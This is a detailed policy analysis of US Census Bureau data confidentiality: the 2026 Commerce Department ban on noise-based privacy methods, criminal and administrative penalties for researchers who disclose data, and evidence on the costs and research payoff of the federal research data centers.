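The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An observer can therefore learn very little about whether that person is in the data. A standard way to meet this test for a simple count is to add random noise that averages 1/ε in size, here 10 people. An error of 10 hardly matters in a city of 50,000 but makes the count for a hamlet of 20 nearly useless.

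The Bureau used methods based on this principle for the 2020 census, after its own tests had exposed weaknesses in its 2010 method, which swapped the records of some similar households between nearby places. The tests showed that someone could re-identify more than 52 million people, about one in six, by linking census records to commercial data, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

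Re-identification can reveal sensitive personal information. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* cites research showing that an attacker could identify transgender teenagers by finding people whose reported sex changed between censuses.

### The Commerce Department's order

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce banned the use of noise in the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order allows suppression only if the law prohibits coarsening, the preferred method, or if coarsening would "substantially defeat" the product's accuracy or usability. Before publishing any product, the agencies must evaluate the laws that apply to it. The order does not override any statute, so the duty of confidentiality in Title 13 still applies.

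Bureau officials gave data users at the August session reasons beyond the stated aim of accuracy. They said that noise is hard to explain to the public and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. Officials also argued that users can see when a figure is coarse or missing but not when it contains noise. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, described the order as a blunt statement that the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected", according to Hart.

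This is a fair objection to swapping, which leaves no visible mark on a table. It is a weaker objection to differential privacy, because an agency can publish how much noise it added. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, differential privacy let the Bureau be more open about the effect on data quality than in past censuses.

Critics objected to both the decision and how the department made it. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families complained in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' own experts. The Association of Public Data Users (2026) called coarsening and suppression two of the oldest and crudest methods. Five research organizations, including that association, urged the department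 to rescind the order or at least publish a plan for carrying it out, according to APPAM's *Protecting Data Privacy and Research Integrity*.

The department's motive for the order is also disputed. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report that leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity, and they call this a pretext. The leaked plans are evidence of how officials meant to use the order, but weaker evidence of why the department issued it.

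Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in government, defends part of the department's position. He argues that choosing ε was always a policy decision about acceptable risk, although Bureau staff had long presented it as a technical one. He is right that no formula can settle how much risk is acceptable. But the order bans all noise. A department that wanted more accuracy could have told the Bureau to use a larger ε, which means less noise, and left the choice of method to its statisticians.

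The order did not name the banned techniques, so the Bureau had to interpret it. In a July 31 update to the Disclosure Review Board's rules, it counted swapping as noise, and also artificial records when they are the final protection for a published product. It still allows probabilistic rounding, which rounds a figure up or down at random. For example, a count of 12 might become 10 three times out of five and 15 the other two, so the average stays at 12. This also adds random error to published figures, but the Bureau permits it because the underlying records stay unchanged. The Bureau does not allow it for the 2030 census, and other products need approval one by one.

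The effects on the Bureau's publications vary, according to the Census Bureau and to Jarosz and colleagues' account of the August session.

| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Publish test data in 2027, and decide on methods after public feedback |
| American Community Survey, five-year files | Phase noise out, with the first file entirely free of it covering 2025 to 2029 |
| Linked employer-employee statistics | Keep using noise until about a dozen states revise agreements that require it |
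| County Business Patterns | Look for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | Little change, because they already rely on suppression |

The 2030 census will be the hardest case. The last redistricting file the Bureau published without noise was for 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level figures only for some areas.

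Research data center papers remain exempt because the Bureau does not treat an outside researcher's work as its own publication, so the disclaimer now has a practical effect. The status of joint projects with Bureau staff is less certain. Hart reported in early August that the Bureau was still reviewing them. Two weeks later the Bureau listed its employees' working papers as exempt, which suggests that joint papers will also qualify.

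The order could still affect researchers indirectly. They may not release a table cell that the Bureau has suppressed in its own tables, so if the Bureau suppresses more cells, they will be able to publish fewer, even though their papers are exempt. The Bureau also could not adopt a researcher's noise-protected county estimates as an official product, so such estimates would be a less useful benefit to offer in a proposal. Demand for the centers will probably rise as public files lose detail. Jarosz and colleagues report that data users worry about the cost of access and about delays for smaller institutions. More researchers would also mean more requests for the same officers and board to review.

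## Criminal penalties and lesser sanctions

A researcher who discloses information about an identifiable person or business may commit a crime under section 214 of Title 13, which carries up to five years in prison. The Bureau can punish lesser breaches itself with suspensions, bans and letters to the researcher's university.

### What section 214 covers

Section 214 applies to employees and staff members who have taken the oath, and to local census liaisons. It covers anyone "being or having been" such a person, so it still applies to a professor who gave up her access thirty years ago. It does not apply to someone who never took the oath. If a sworn economist e-mails one factory's sales to her unsworn co-author, section 214 covers only her, though prosecutors might charge him as an accomplice if he asked for the figure.

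The crime is publishing or communicating confidential information, even to one friend. Someone who looks up a neighbor's answers, or trades a company's shares based on its unpublished sales, does not commit this crime unless they tell someone else the information. Prosecutors would have to charge the share trader under another law, such as the one against securities fraud.

A disclosure is a crime only if Section 9 forbids it and the accused obtained the information through her work for the Bureau. A researcher may therefore repeat an average that the Bureau has cleared, or a sales figure that a factory's owner told her outside that work.

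Until 1976, the crime consisted of releasing information without written permission from the Secretary of Commerce or an authorized official. An employee who published a harmless average without permission could have committed a crime, while an official's permission could have protected someone who released a company's answers. Neither is true now, because Congress made the crime depend on section 9. It also raised the maximum prison term from two years to five and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $5,000.

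Section 214 specifies no state of mind. Section 213, which punishes Bureau staff who file false reports, covers those who act "willfully and knowingly", and both crimes derive partly from the same section of an older census law. A prosecutor could argue that Congress left those words out of section 214 on purpose, so that even an accidental disclosure is a crime. The Census Bureau warns, in a brochure on tax data reprinted in its handbook, that Title 13 penalties can apply to someone who mistakenly gives confidential data to the wrong person.

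To convict a researcher, a court would probably require that she knew the facts that made her conduct criminal. American judges usually presume that Congress does not mean to imprison people who lacked that knowledge, even when a statute is silent. Under that presumption, an economist who knowingly handed over a factory's sales figures would be guilty even if she thought the rules allowed it, but one who published a table without realizing that a reader could work out a firm's sales from it probably would not be.

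### A fine of $5,000 or $250,000

Section 214 still sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Census Bureau tells new employees that it is $250,000. The higher figure comes from section 3571 of Title 18, a general law on criminal fines that Congress passed in the 1980s. It lets a court fine an individual up to the greatest of several amounts, including the one in the law that defines the crime and $250,000 for any felony. Wrongful disclosure is a felony because it is punishable by more than a year in prison.

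Under *18 U.S.C. § 3571* (FindLaw), a lower fine applies only if the law defining the crime expressly exempts the crime from the general rule. Section 214 contains no such exemption. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors (2024) applies the same reasoning to tax crimes, citing a 2005 decision by a federal appeals court. The Congressional Research Service calls it only "possible" that the higher fines apply to section 214, but the Bureau's reading is stronger. The handbook's note that the fine "has been increased" is slightly misleading, because Congress never changed the figure in section 214 itself.

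The maximum fine can exceed $250,000 when a crime brings someone a profit or causes someone a loss. The court may then fine the offender up to twice the profit or loss, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* explains. A researcher who sold a company's figures to an investor for $400,000 could be fined $800,000.

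### Tax records and other agencies' data

A researcher who uses tax records or another agency's data is subject to further laws.

| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 214 of Title 13 | Disclosing protected census information | None stated | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Section 7213 of Title 26 | Disclosing tax information | Willful | Five years and $250,000 (the section itself gives $5,000) |
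| Section 7213A of Title 26 | Looking at tax information without authorization | Willful | One year and $100,000 (the section itself gives $1,000) |
| Section 7431 of Title 26 | Looking at or disclosing tax information without authorization | Knowing or negligent | No prison, but the taxpayer can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation |
| CIPSEA | Disclosing information that an agency collected for statistics | Knowing and willful | Five years and $250,000 |

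Unlike the law protecting tax data, section 214 does not make it a crime merely to look at records without permission. A doctoral student who looks up her landlord's company in a file containing tax data could go to prison, even if she tells nobody. If the file held only census answers, the same search would break the Bureau's rules and could end her project, but it would not be a crime under section 214. The difference matters less for research on firms, which usually involves some tax data.

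It is debatable whether the tax crimes apply to an unpaid researcher. Sections 7213 and 7213A cover mainly federal officers and employees and certain contractors, and neither mentions people with Special Sworn Status. Section 214 of Title 13 had a similar gap until Congress added sworn staff in 1976. A defense lawyer could cite the Atlanta center's statement that sworn researchers are not federal employees. The Bureau maintains that Title 13 also protects the tax data it holds, so prosecutors could use section 214 if a researcher had disclosed something, but not if she had only looked at records without disclosing anything. Her status also affects lawsuits, because under section 7431 a taxpayer sues the government over a federal employee's breach but sues anyone else personally.

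CIPSEA avoids both uncertainties. The National Academies' *Risks of Access* explains that it covers an agency's "agents" as well as its employees, and punishes only knowing and willful breaches. A researcher who uses another agency's data under CIPSEA therefore has a clearer idea of what could send her to prison than one who uses only census data.

### Suspensions, bans and letters

The Bureau's breach policy for the research data centers is a December 2020 memorandum, reprinted in the handbook. It is much more lenient toward a release that the Bureau would have approved if the researcher had asked than toward one that breaks the law.

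| Breach | Sanction | Who receives a letter or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Approvable release, first offense | Suspension from the centers for a period the network's director chooses | The center's executive director and the researcher's supervisor, such as a dean |
| Approvable release, second offense | One-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when the current one ends | The executive director and the head of the researcher's institution |
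| Approvable release, third offense | Immediate suspension of Special Sworn Status and a lifetime ban on applying | The executive director and the head of the institution |
| Unlawful release | Immediate suspension of Special Sworn Status, with a possible lifetime ban and referral to the Justice Department | The executive director and the head of the institution, and the IRS if tax data are involved |

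An economist who puts an uncleared estimate on a conference slide has probably committed no crime if the estimate describes 60,000 firms and meets the usual disclosure rules, but the Census Bureau will suspend her and may write to her dean. If the slide shows one plant's sales, she loses her Special Sworn Status at once, and the Bureau's deputy director decides what else to do, in some cases with the IRS.

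Some releases would not have been approved but would be hard to prosecute as unlawful. For example, the Disclosure Review Board would have refused a table that went over the limit on the number of estimates from one sample, even if the table identified nobody. The policy also counts looking at records without authorization as a breach, but its scale of sanctions covers only disclosure, so the Bureau would have to decide how to punish someone who only looked.

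Anyone who suspects a breach involving information about an identifiable person must report it within an hour. For other confidential data the policy allows one business day, although the main part of the handbook tells researchers to report every breach immediately. Investigators establish which law protects the data and whether the release was deliberate. They also ask whether the researcher reported the release herself and whether the Bureau would have approved it. They keep her identity confidential until they have verified the breach, and she can then submit a statement or rebuttal. If the data do not identify a person and she denies the release, the head of the Bureau's division must consult the executive director of an uninvolved center before deciding.

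The Bureau may be more lenient about an accident, especially one that the researcher reported. It can decide not to tell her supervisor about a first offense, and can write to the supervisor about a second without telling the university's president. The policy allows no such leniency for an unlawful release. Two or more breaches at one center within 12 months can lead the Bureau to close it temporarily or permanently, so other researchers there could lose access too.

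### The enforcement record

No prosecution under section 214 has come to light, of a sworn researcher or anyone else. CounselStack's legal research page *13 U.S.C. § 214* lists two authorities on the section, a 1958 court ruling on evidence and a 2010 Justice Department opinion, and neither is a prosecution. Such lists draw mostly on published opinions, so they might omit a small case that ended in a guilty plea.

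No leak by a sworn researcher has come to light. The government itself made the best-known disclosures of census records, during wartime. In 2005 the National Academies reported no documented evidence that researchers had harmed anyone by misusing data or handling it carelessly, but added that very little was known about how many breaches occur.

Some agencies license researchers to keep confidential files at their own universities, and audits of these licensees provide more direct evidence. The National Research Council panel cited an early review of audits by the National Center for Education Statistics, which found careless handling of files but no breach of confidentiality. A later review found that enforcement across the government was weak and that most or all violations came from carelessness or failure to follow procedures. These researchers could have copied the files more easily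 in their own offices than in a research data center, so the findings suggest that deliberate leaks by academics are rare. However, inspections of locks and passwords would not detect a researcher disclosing confidential information in conversation.

### Charles Littlejohn and the tax records

The best real test of a comparable penalty is the case of Charles Littlejohn, who worked as an IRS contractor through the consulting firm Booz Allen. Federal prosecutors said that he "reorganized his entire life" in 2017 to steal Donald Trump's tax records, and that he asked to rejoin the firm because the job would give him access to IRS systems, according to Rizzo's *Ex-IRS contractor who leaked Trump's tax returns sentenced to 5 years*. He gave Trump's records to the New York Times. In the summer of 2020 he took records on thousands of the country's wealthiest people and later gave them to ProPublica,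 a nonprofit news organization, which used them in more than 50 articles. According to the Justice Department, he evaded detection by the IRS and later destroyed evidence.

Prosecutors charged him in September 2023, three years after the Times published its articles on Trump's returns. He pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorized disclosure under the tax code. In January 2024 Judge Ana Reyes sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for one count, and fined him $5,000, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *IRS consultant charged with leaking tax returns to two news outlets* (2023). The federal sentencing guidelines, which do not bind judges, had suggested a year to a year and a half, according to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw. Reyes said she chose the maximum to deter others who might feel "an obligation to break the law," the AP reported.

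Littlejohn appealed, arguing that the sentence was out of proportion to his crime. Booz Allen (2025) filed a brief supporting the government, arguing that he received more time than other leakers because he had breached the public trust. The firm had an interest in distancing itself from him. The D.C. Circuit upheld the sentence in July 2026 (*United States v. Charles Littlejohn*, 2026).

A sworn researcher who leaked on the scale Littlejohn did could expect similar treatment, since section 214 carries the same maximum prison term as the tax offense. A researcher who revealed one company's payroll would probably receive far less. Even Littlejohn's fine was only 2% of the $250,000 allowed under the general fines law, so the higher maximum may matter more in training researchers than in sentencing.

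The threat of prison did not stop Littlejohn. At his sentencing he said that he expected to face consequences and had acted on a sincere but misguided belief. If he already expected punishment when he leaked the records, a longer maximum sentence would hardly have changed his mind. But he also tried to avoid detection, which suggests he hoped to escape punishment. The threat might have worked better if he had thought he was likely to be caught.

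### Why there may be so few cases

The threat of criminal penalties could reasonably explain the Bureau's clean record, but the record would also be clean if the threat had no effect. The secure laboratory makes it hard to copy files, and an economist who wants to publish a paper about thousands of firms has little use for one firm's secrets. The license audits support the second explanation, because licensed researchers rarely leaked data even though enforcement was weak.

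Breaches may also go undetected, since no log would record a researcher repeating one company's figures in conversation. The Bureau has had trouble detecting even more visible problems. After attackers exploited some of its servers, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that it had been slow to discover the attack and had kept too few logs to investigate it properly, HSToday reported. Those attackers were outsiders, so the audit is not evidence about researchers, but it does show that a lack of detected breaches is only limited evidence that none occurred.

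The Bureau may also settle cases quietly. Its policy does not require it to publish suspensions or warning letters, and it may choose not to involve the Justice Department even when a release was unlawful. It has good reason to avoid publicity, which could discourage people from answering surveys and draw more attention to the confidential facts the researcher revealed.

The National Research Council panel argued that nobody can tell whether the penalties work unless agencies count breaches. It reported that statistical agencies and individual researchers had generally resisted research on the subject, and it recommended that agencies monitor breaches continuously. The Bureau could go further and publish, without naming anyone, how many suspected breaches it investigates and confirms each year and how many people it suspends or refers for prosecution. A few dozen suspensions and no referrals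 would mean that the Bureau catches mistakes and settles them itself, while no suspensions in a decade would suggest either very careful researchers or poor detection.

Large leaks probably have not happened, because stolen records tend to surface when somebody uses them, though small leaks are less likely to surface. The records Littlejohn stole appeared in newspapers. In 1996 investigators found that outsiders had bribed ten Social Security employees to steal personal information, which the thieves used to activate other people's credit cards.

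### What prison adds

For a mid-career economist, losing access to the data for life would end several lines of research, and a letter to her university's president might lead to her dismissal. She is much more likely to face these sanctions than prison. No judge is known to have imposed a prison term under section 214, so the threat of one probably does little to make her more careful.

The threat of prison matters more for people with no access or academic career left to lose, such as a retired professor or a former doctoral student who now works at a hedge fund. The former student would not care about a ban from the research data centers and might profit from what he remembers. Both swore to keep the records secret for life, and criminal prosecution is the main sanction that still applies to them after their projects end.

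A criminal law also lets investigators use search warrants and subpoenas. The Census Bureau can read its own logs and question a researcher, but it cannot search her phone or bank records. If she denies selling a figure to an investor, only a criminal investigation is likely to find the payment.

The threat of prison does little to prevent carelessness, which seems to cause most violations, and it may discourage people from admitting mistakes. A researcher who finds a page of confidential notes in her bag at home should call the Bureau at once, but if she fears prosecution, she might shred the page and tell nobody. Her colleagues might advise her to keep quiet, because a second breach within a year could close their center. The Bureau could reduce this problem by promising not to refer accidental breaches for prosecution if researchers report them promptly. It is now lenient only about releases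 that it would have approved anyway.

Other sanctions could put more pressure on universities. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, licenses some of its data on the condition that a serious violator can lose all current funding from the study's sponsor and be refused future funding. The violator's whole institution may also lose its current funding, which gives universities a financial reason to supervise their researchers. The Census Bureau sends universities letters about breaches, but these carry no financial penalty. Closing a center would punish innocent users as well as the host.

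The penalties may also help reassure the people who answer the Bureau's questions. The National Research Council panel suggested that surveys tell respondents that researchers face fines and prison terms if they break their pledge. After the 2000 census, a Gallup survey asked people whether they thought the government used census answers against the people who gave them, to find illegal immigrants, or to keep track of troublemakers. Of those who believed none of these, 86% had mailed back their census form, compared with 74% of those who believed all three. The survey did not test whether knowing about the prison term would have made people less afraid of misuse.

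## What the network has produced, for whom and at what cost

The oath, the secure rooms and the reviews take money and time. Their best-measured benefit is published economics research, some of which has shaped the field. According to Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero's *U.S. Census Data in Economic Research* (2024), Census Bureau records on individual plants showed how exporters differ from other firms, and those facts inspired Marc Melitz's 2003 model of how trade shifts production toward an industry's more productive firms. By the end of 2019, more than 3,850 scholarly works and 640 policy documents had cited Hsieh and Klenow's factory study. But famous papers are not enough to measure what the centers add, because talented economists might have written other good papers without them.

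### Thirty-one openings as a natural experiment

Nagaraj and Tranchero addressed this problem by treating the opening of 31 centers between 1994 and 2019 as a natural experiment, in which outside events give only some of a group of similar people access to something. In those years almost everyone had to visit a center or the Bureau's headquarters to see the records, so a center on campus made the data much easier to use for the economists there and changed little for those elsewhere.

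From EconLit, an index of economics publications, they built yearly records for 10,060 economists at US institutions who did mainly empirical work. About 79% never had a center at their institution. Another 532 had one throughout, 928 gained one when a center opened in their city, and 615 gained one by moving. For each economist and year they estimated:

papers = α + β × center + economist effect + (university tier × year) effect + error

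The variable "center" is 0 until the economist first works at an institution with a center, and 1 from then on, even if she leaves. The economist effect removes lasting differences in talent and work habits. The two researchers sorted universities into seven tiers by research strength, and the last effect removes trends shared within a tier. β measures how much more an economist published after gaining a center, beyond any change among economists at comparable universities in the same years.

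| Outcome, per economist per year | Average | Change with a center | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the centers' data | 0.005 | +0.006 | 116% to 118% |
| Other papers citing research that used the data | 0.041 | +0.011 to 0.018 | 26% to 42% |
| Papers in 19 leading journals | 0.126 | +0.023 | 18% |
| Papers weighted by citations received | 4.9 | +1.2 to 1.7 | 25% to 35% |
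| Papers that policy documents cite | 0.252 | +0.036 | 14% |

Use of the data more than doubled, but from a very small base. For a department of 45 economists, the median size at host institutions, the estimates imply one extra paper using the data about every four years and one extra paper in a leading journal every year. The second figure is quite uncertain, since its margin of error covers gains from about 5% to 31%.

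Before the centers opened, economists who later gained one had the same productivity trend as the others, which suggests that centers did not simply open where economists were already becoming more productive. The gains then built up over several years, as one would expect given publication delays. The two researchers also found no gain among theorists at the same universities, who have little use for factory records, so a general influx of money for economics is an unlikely explanation. Among empirical economists, those in labor, trade, public and environmental economics gained more than those in fields such as development, whose researchers rarely need American records. Departments with new centers did not grow or hire more star economists.

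A concern that is harder to rule out is that the energetic professor who wins a center may also organize seminars and push colleagues toward better work, which could explain some of the gains. Nagaraj and Tranchero left the grant winners out of the sample, but this removes only their papers, not their influence on colleagues. Gains also appeared at other universities in the same city, which is better evidence that the center itself mattered. A change of more than 16% in the underlying trend would still be enough to make the result for leading journals statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Nagaraj and Tranchero consider so large a shift implausible.

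### Gains among economists who never used a center

Direct use of the data cannot explain most of the gain. A center adds about 0.023 papers a year in leading journals but only about 0.006 papers a year that use its data. Even if all the papers using the data appeared in leading journals, about three-quarters of the gain would have to come from papers that did not use the data. When the two researchers excluded everyone who had ever published with the data, the estimated gains fell by only 21% to 25%.

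They attribute the rest to spillovers, meaning that economists learn from colleagues who use the records. Hsieh, for example, learned what the Berkeley center's data could do from a graduate student who was using them for her dissertation. He began the factory project in 2006, though the center had been open since 1999. Economists who gained a center became 9% more likely to publish on topics typical of the centers' research. They also made more use of administrative records from other sources and of quasi-experimental methods, which treat events such as a change in the law as if they were experiments. They did not run more actual experiments, so they were probably not just following a general fashion for rigor.

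Two further tests support this account. Economists gained only if they had cited research from the centers, or if they had more colleagues than usual who used the data. The citation test is weak, because someone who publishes more has more chances to cite that research. The colleague test is better, though departments with many data users may differ in other ways. The spillovers are therefore the least certain part of the study, and most of the 18% depends on them.

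### Papers written with the records

Nagaraj, Tranchero and Fernando Stipanicic found that 589 of the 91,570 articles US-based researchers published in 158 economics journals between 1991 and 2019 used the Bureau's confidential data. The share rose from 0.21% in 1991 to 1.27% in 2019. Almost 6% of all the articles cited at least one paper that used the data. Because some authors leave out the disclaimer that the Bureau requires, the three also matched publications to a list of approved projects, which they obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request.

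Papers that use the data do better on every measure, but a raw comparison mixes the value of the data with the ability of the researchers who get access. Comparing papers by the same author partly corrects for this. The last column of the table also adjusts for field and year.

| Measure | Papers using the data | Other papers | Difference between papers by the same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in one of the top five journals | 14.6% | 7.7% | 5.6 percentage points |
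| Citations | 7.3 a year | 4.0 a year | 28% more, within the same journal |
| At least one policy document cites the paper | 75% | 44% | 11.6 percentage points |
| Policy citations | 2.4 a year | 0.6 a year | 80% more, within the same journal |

The raw gap in citations is 82%, so much of it reflects who writes the papers and where they publish them. The gap in top-five publication shrinks less. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the same-author difference as a 50% higher likelihood of reaching a top-five journal, but 5.6 points is closer to 60% of the 9% average in that comparison.

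Comparing papers by the same author does not control for the author's choice of project. An economist who expects to wait most of a year for approval will probably save the application for her best idea, and that paper might do well even if the data added little. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, reply that the staggered openings rule out such selection. The openings are good evidence that access raises an economist's total output, but not that any particular paper gets 28% more citations because of its data.

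The trend over time is a better reply. If the long wait had been filtering out weak ideas, quality should have fallen as centers opened and access became easier. Instead, the share of these papers in top-five journals stayed at about 15%. New datasets probably helped keep it there. Papers based on an older file of factory records became less likely to reach a top journal as economists used up the obvious questions. The Longitudinal Business Database, which covers the whole economy, then let them study new ones.

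Policy citations are a less precise measure of value, since a government report can cite a study without using its findings. The interviewees thought policymakers cite this research because it can show effects on small groups that a public sample would miss.

### Who is left out

About 59% of papers using the data had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, against 38% of other papers. The gap remains after adjusting for field, year, seniority and number of authors. Papers using the data were also somewhat more likely to have an author from a top-ten department (42% against 35%), but they had more authors on average (2.1 against 1.5), and each additional author is another chance to include someone from such a department.

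Figures from Nagaraj and colleagues show that established economists have an advantage in using the data but are not its only users. Most of the papers had no author from a top-ten department, and 41% had no author with an earlier top-five publication. These figures do not fully support their conclusion that use is limited to established researchers from prestigious institutions.

Distance is a clearer barrier. Several administrators told Nagaraj and Tranchero that a one-hour commute is enough to stop a researcher from applying. Publication records fit that impression. Use of the data falls by more than half at 50 miles from a center, and beyond five miles, most researchers who use it have outside funding.

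Money helps because a professor can hire a research assistant to take the oath and work at the center. This practice is legitimate and fits the makeup of the teams, which more often pair a senior economist with a junior one. A professor with no grant at a small college an hour from the nearest center has to make the drive herself between classes. Less research-intensive universities gained centers at about the same pace as prestigious ones, so the network's growth did not cause this inequality. But a new center does little for nearby researchers who cannot afford to use it.

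Waiting is also riskier for some researchers than for others. One interviewee said it would be "dangerous" for a first-year assistant professor to count on a center's data to earn tenure, because the work takes so long. Doctoral students who start early can do well, and professors with tenure can wait. Some economists avoid the problem by using German or Dutch records, which are easier to get. Those records can be used to test a general theory, but not to answer a question about the United States.

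These figures all end in 2019, before remote access spread. Working from home should matter most to people who live far from a center, but whether the mix of users has changed since is unknown.

### Who pays

The Census Bureau does not charge researchers for its data. According to its *FSRDC Network Fees* page, partner institutions reimburse it for the administrator, disclosure review and some related costs, and may pass these on to users. In *Restricted Access US Census Data and the Federal Statistical RDC Program* (2020), Wayne Gray, then the executive director of the Boston center, described the arrangement as a 50/50 split between the Bureau and the host.

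The Bureau estimates that a host pays up to about $185,000 a year, most of it for the administrator's salary and overhead. Gray's center reported almost the same figure. A new host must also spend about $150,000 to bring a room up to the security standards, and the NSF has usually offered about $300,000 toward startup costs. The centers' directors put the cost of running the network at more than $7 million a year in 2021, excluding rent and construction.

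Members of a consortium share these costs and may waive fees for their own researchers, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Member Institutions* page. The customary charge for outsiders is $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* page, while Penn's own researchers pay nothing. Some partner agencies add their own fees. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) charges each project a flat annual fee. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), charges by the number of years of survey data, according to the CDC's *Fees and Invoicing* page.

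| Who charges | Fee |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Nothing directly |
| Research data center | Often nothing for consortium members; usually $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year for others |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, fiscal year 2027 | $7,744 in the first year, then $2,032 a year |
| National Center for Health Statistics | $3,000 for up to six years of data, plus $750 for each further two years, and possibly $1,800 for each person who needs Special Sworn Status |
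| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | Nothing for the data, though researchers may have to pay for processing their sworn status |

At 2027 rates, a five-year project that combines census records with data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis would cost about $15,900 in agency fees. A professor at a member university might pay nothing else. A professor at a nonmember university 20 miles away would also pay $75,000 to $100,000 in center fees, which is more than many small social science grants provide, and would still have to cover travel or an assistant.

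### Whether a center is worth its cost

Nagaraj and Tranchero also examined whether opening a center pays off for universities. They attributed 77% of its costs to economics, because 597 of the 771 projects in the network's history were in that field. They estimated how many extra papers in leading journals a center would bring over 20 years and calculated how much each would have to be worth to cover the cost.

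Their preferred value for a paper is $26,916. An earlier study found that one more publication raises an assistant professor's chance of tenure by 5.7%. They valued tenure, compared with moving to a lower-ranked university, at $472,205 in lifetime salary, and 5.7% of that is $26,916. Two other methods gave $29,828 and $31,167.

By this measure, whether a center is worth its cost is a close question. If a host has four partner universities whose economists gain 65% as much as its own, a paper must be worth $47,094 for the center to break even. With eight such partners, the figure falls to $29,772. Nagaraj and Tranchero say in the body of their paper that the value of a center is evident for a consortium of four or five institutions, but the calculation in their appendix does not support this at their preferred price. Even if five partners each gained slightly more than the host, the break-even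 value would be about $28,900. If the gain in leading journals were 5%, the bottom of the 5% to 31% range, the break-even value would be about $100,000 with those five partners and more than $160,000 with the original four.

The centers compare far better with research grants. From an older study of NSF grants to economists, the two researchers calculated that $100,000 buys about half a paper in a leading journal. They estimate 3.14 papers for a mid-sized consortium, over six times as many. Their formula gives that number if five partners each gain more than the host does, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the benefits fade with distance. The smaller consortium of four partners would produce about 1.9 papers, about four times the figure for grants.

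This advantage depends on the spillovers. If the only real gain were the quarter that could come from direct use, the modest consortium would produce about half a paper per $100,000, the same as a grant. The calculation also counts only the host's costs. If the Bureau pays about as much again, as Gray's 50/50 split suggests, the return on total spending is about half as large. However, the calculation also leaves out the doctoral students who use the centers and any public benefit from better policy, which would raise the return. An existing center with many users is probably good value, while a new one in a small consortium is risky because its value depends on how much its members use it.

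### Staff cuts and suspended access in 2025 and 2026

These estimates date from a time when the network was growing and federal agencies were able to support it. All 13 principal statistical agencies have lost staff since early 2025, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). The losses came from buyouts, layoffs, the dismissal of recent hires and an order to return to the office. Four of the agencies that supply data through the centers lost about a fifth of their employees.

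| Agency | Staff in fiscal year 2024 | Staff in fiscal year 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% |

The Census Bureau's total includes many part-time interviewers, and its loss in full-time equivalents was 13%. After losing 2,500 employees, it has begun hiring again and had 82 more at the start of July 2026 than a month earlier. These agency-wide totals do not show how many data center administrators or disclosure reviewers left. The administrators' jobs may have been safer than most because partner institutions reimburse the Bureau for them.

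Budgets changed less than staffing. Most of the agencies received about as much money for fiscal year 2026 as for 2025, which was a cut after inflation. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for substantial reductions at most of them, mainly sparing preparations for the 2030 census. Pierson and colleagues also report proposals to move the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department and the National Center for Health Statistics to a new office within its department. Either move could change who approves research projects.

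Researchers felt the cuts most directly in June 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) suspended some access to restricted data. According to the BLS's *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025), the agency halted both new applications and projects already under way. An economist halfway through a study of workplace injuries, for example, would have lost access to her data. Among other cuts, the agency also stopped collecting consumer prices in parts of the country, according to the American Statistical Association's *Bureau of Labor Statistics* profile. By June 2026 the BLS was again inviting applications through the common portal, which is a hopeful sign but does not in itself restore the projects halted a year earlier.

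Fees hardly moved, with the Bureau of Economic Analysis raising its first-year charge by 1.5% between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, from $7,529 to $7,644. Waiting times are harder to judge because the Census Bureau does not publish actual waits. It now tells researchers to expect a shorter disclosure review than in 2024, despite the staff cuts. The only delay of known length is the application portal's planned freeze of about three weeks in May and June 2026.

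### What nobody has measured

Nagaraj and Tranchero leave the risk to respondents out of their calculation, which in effect sets it at zero. The lack of any known leak suggests that the harm so far has been small, but an estimate would need a count of breaches and some idea of how much each one harmed the person or company concerned. It would also need to account for people who may refuse to answer a survey if they learn that outside researchers can read their replies. The Bureau could measure this effect by describing the research program to a random selection of households and comparing their response rates with those of other households.

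The value to the Bureau is just as uncertain. Nagaraj and Tranchero reason that, because the law requires a benefit, every approved project must have a positive net value for the Bureau's data programs. But a proposal only promises a benefit, and the project may not deliver it. A direct measure would take a sample of technical reports and record whether each led staff to change a question, a sampling method or a business list, and how much the change saved or improved.

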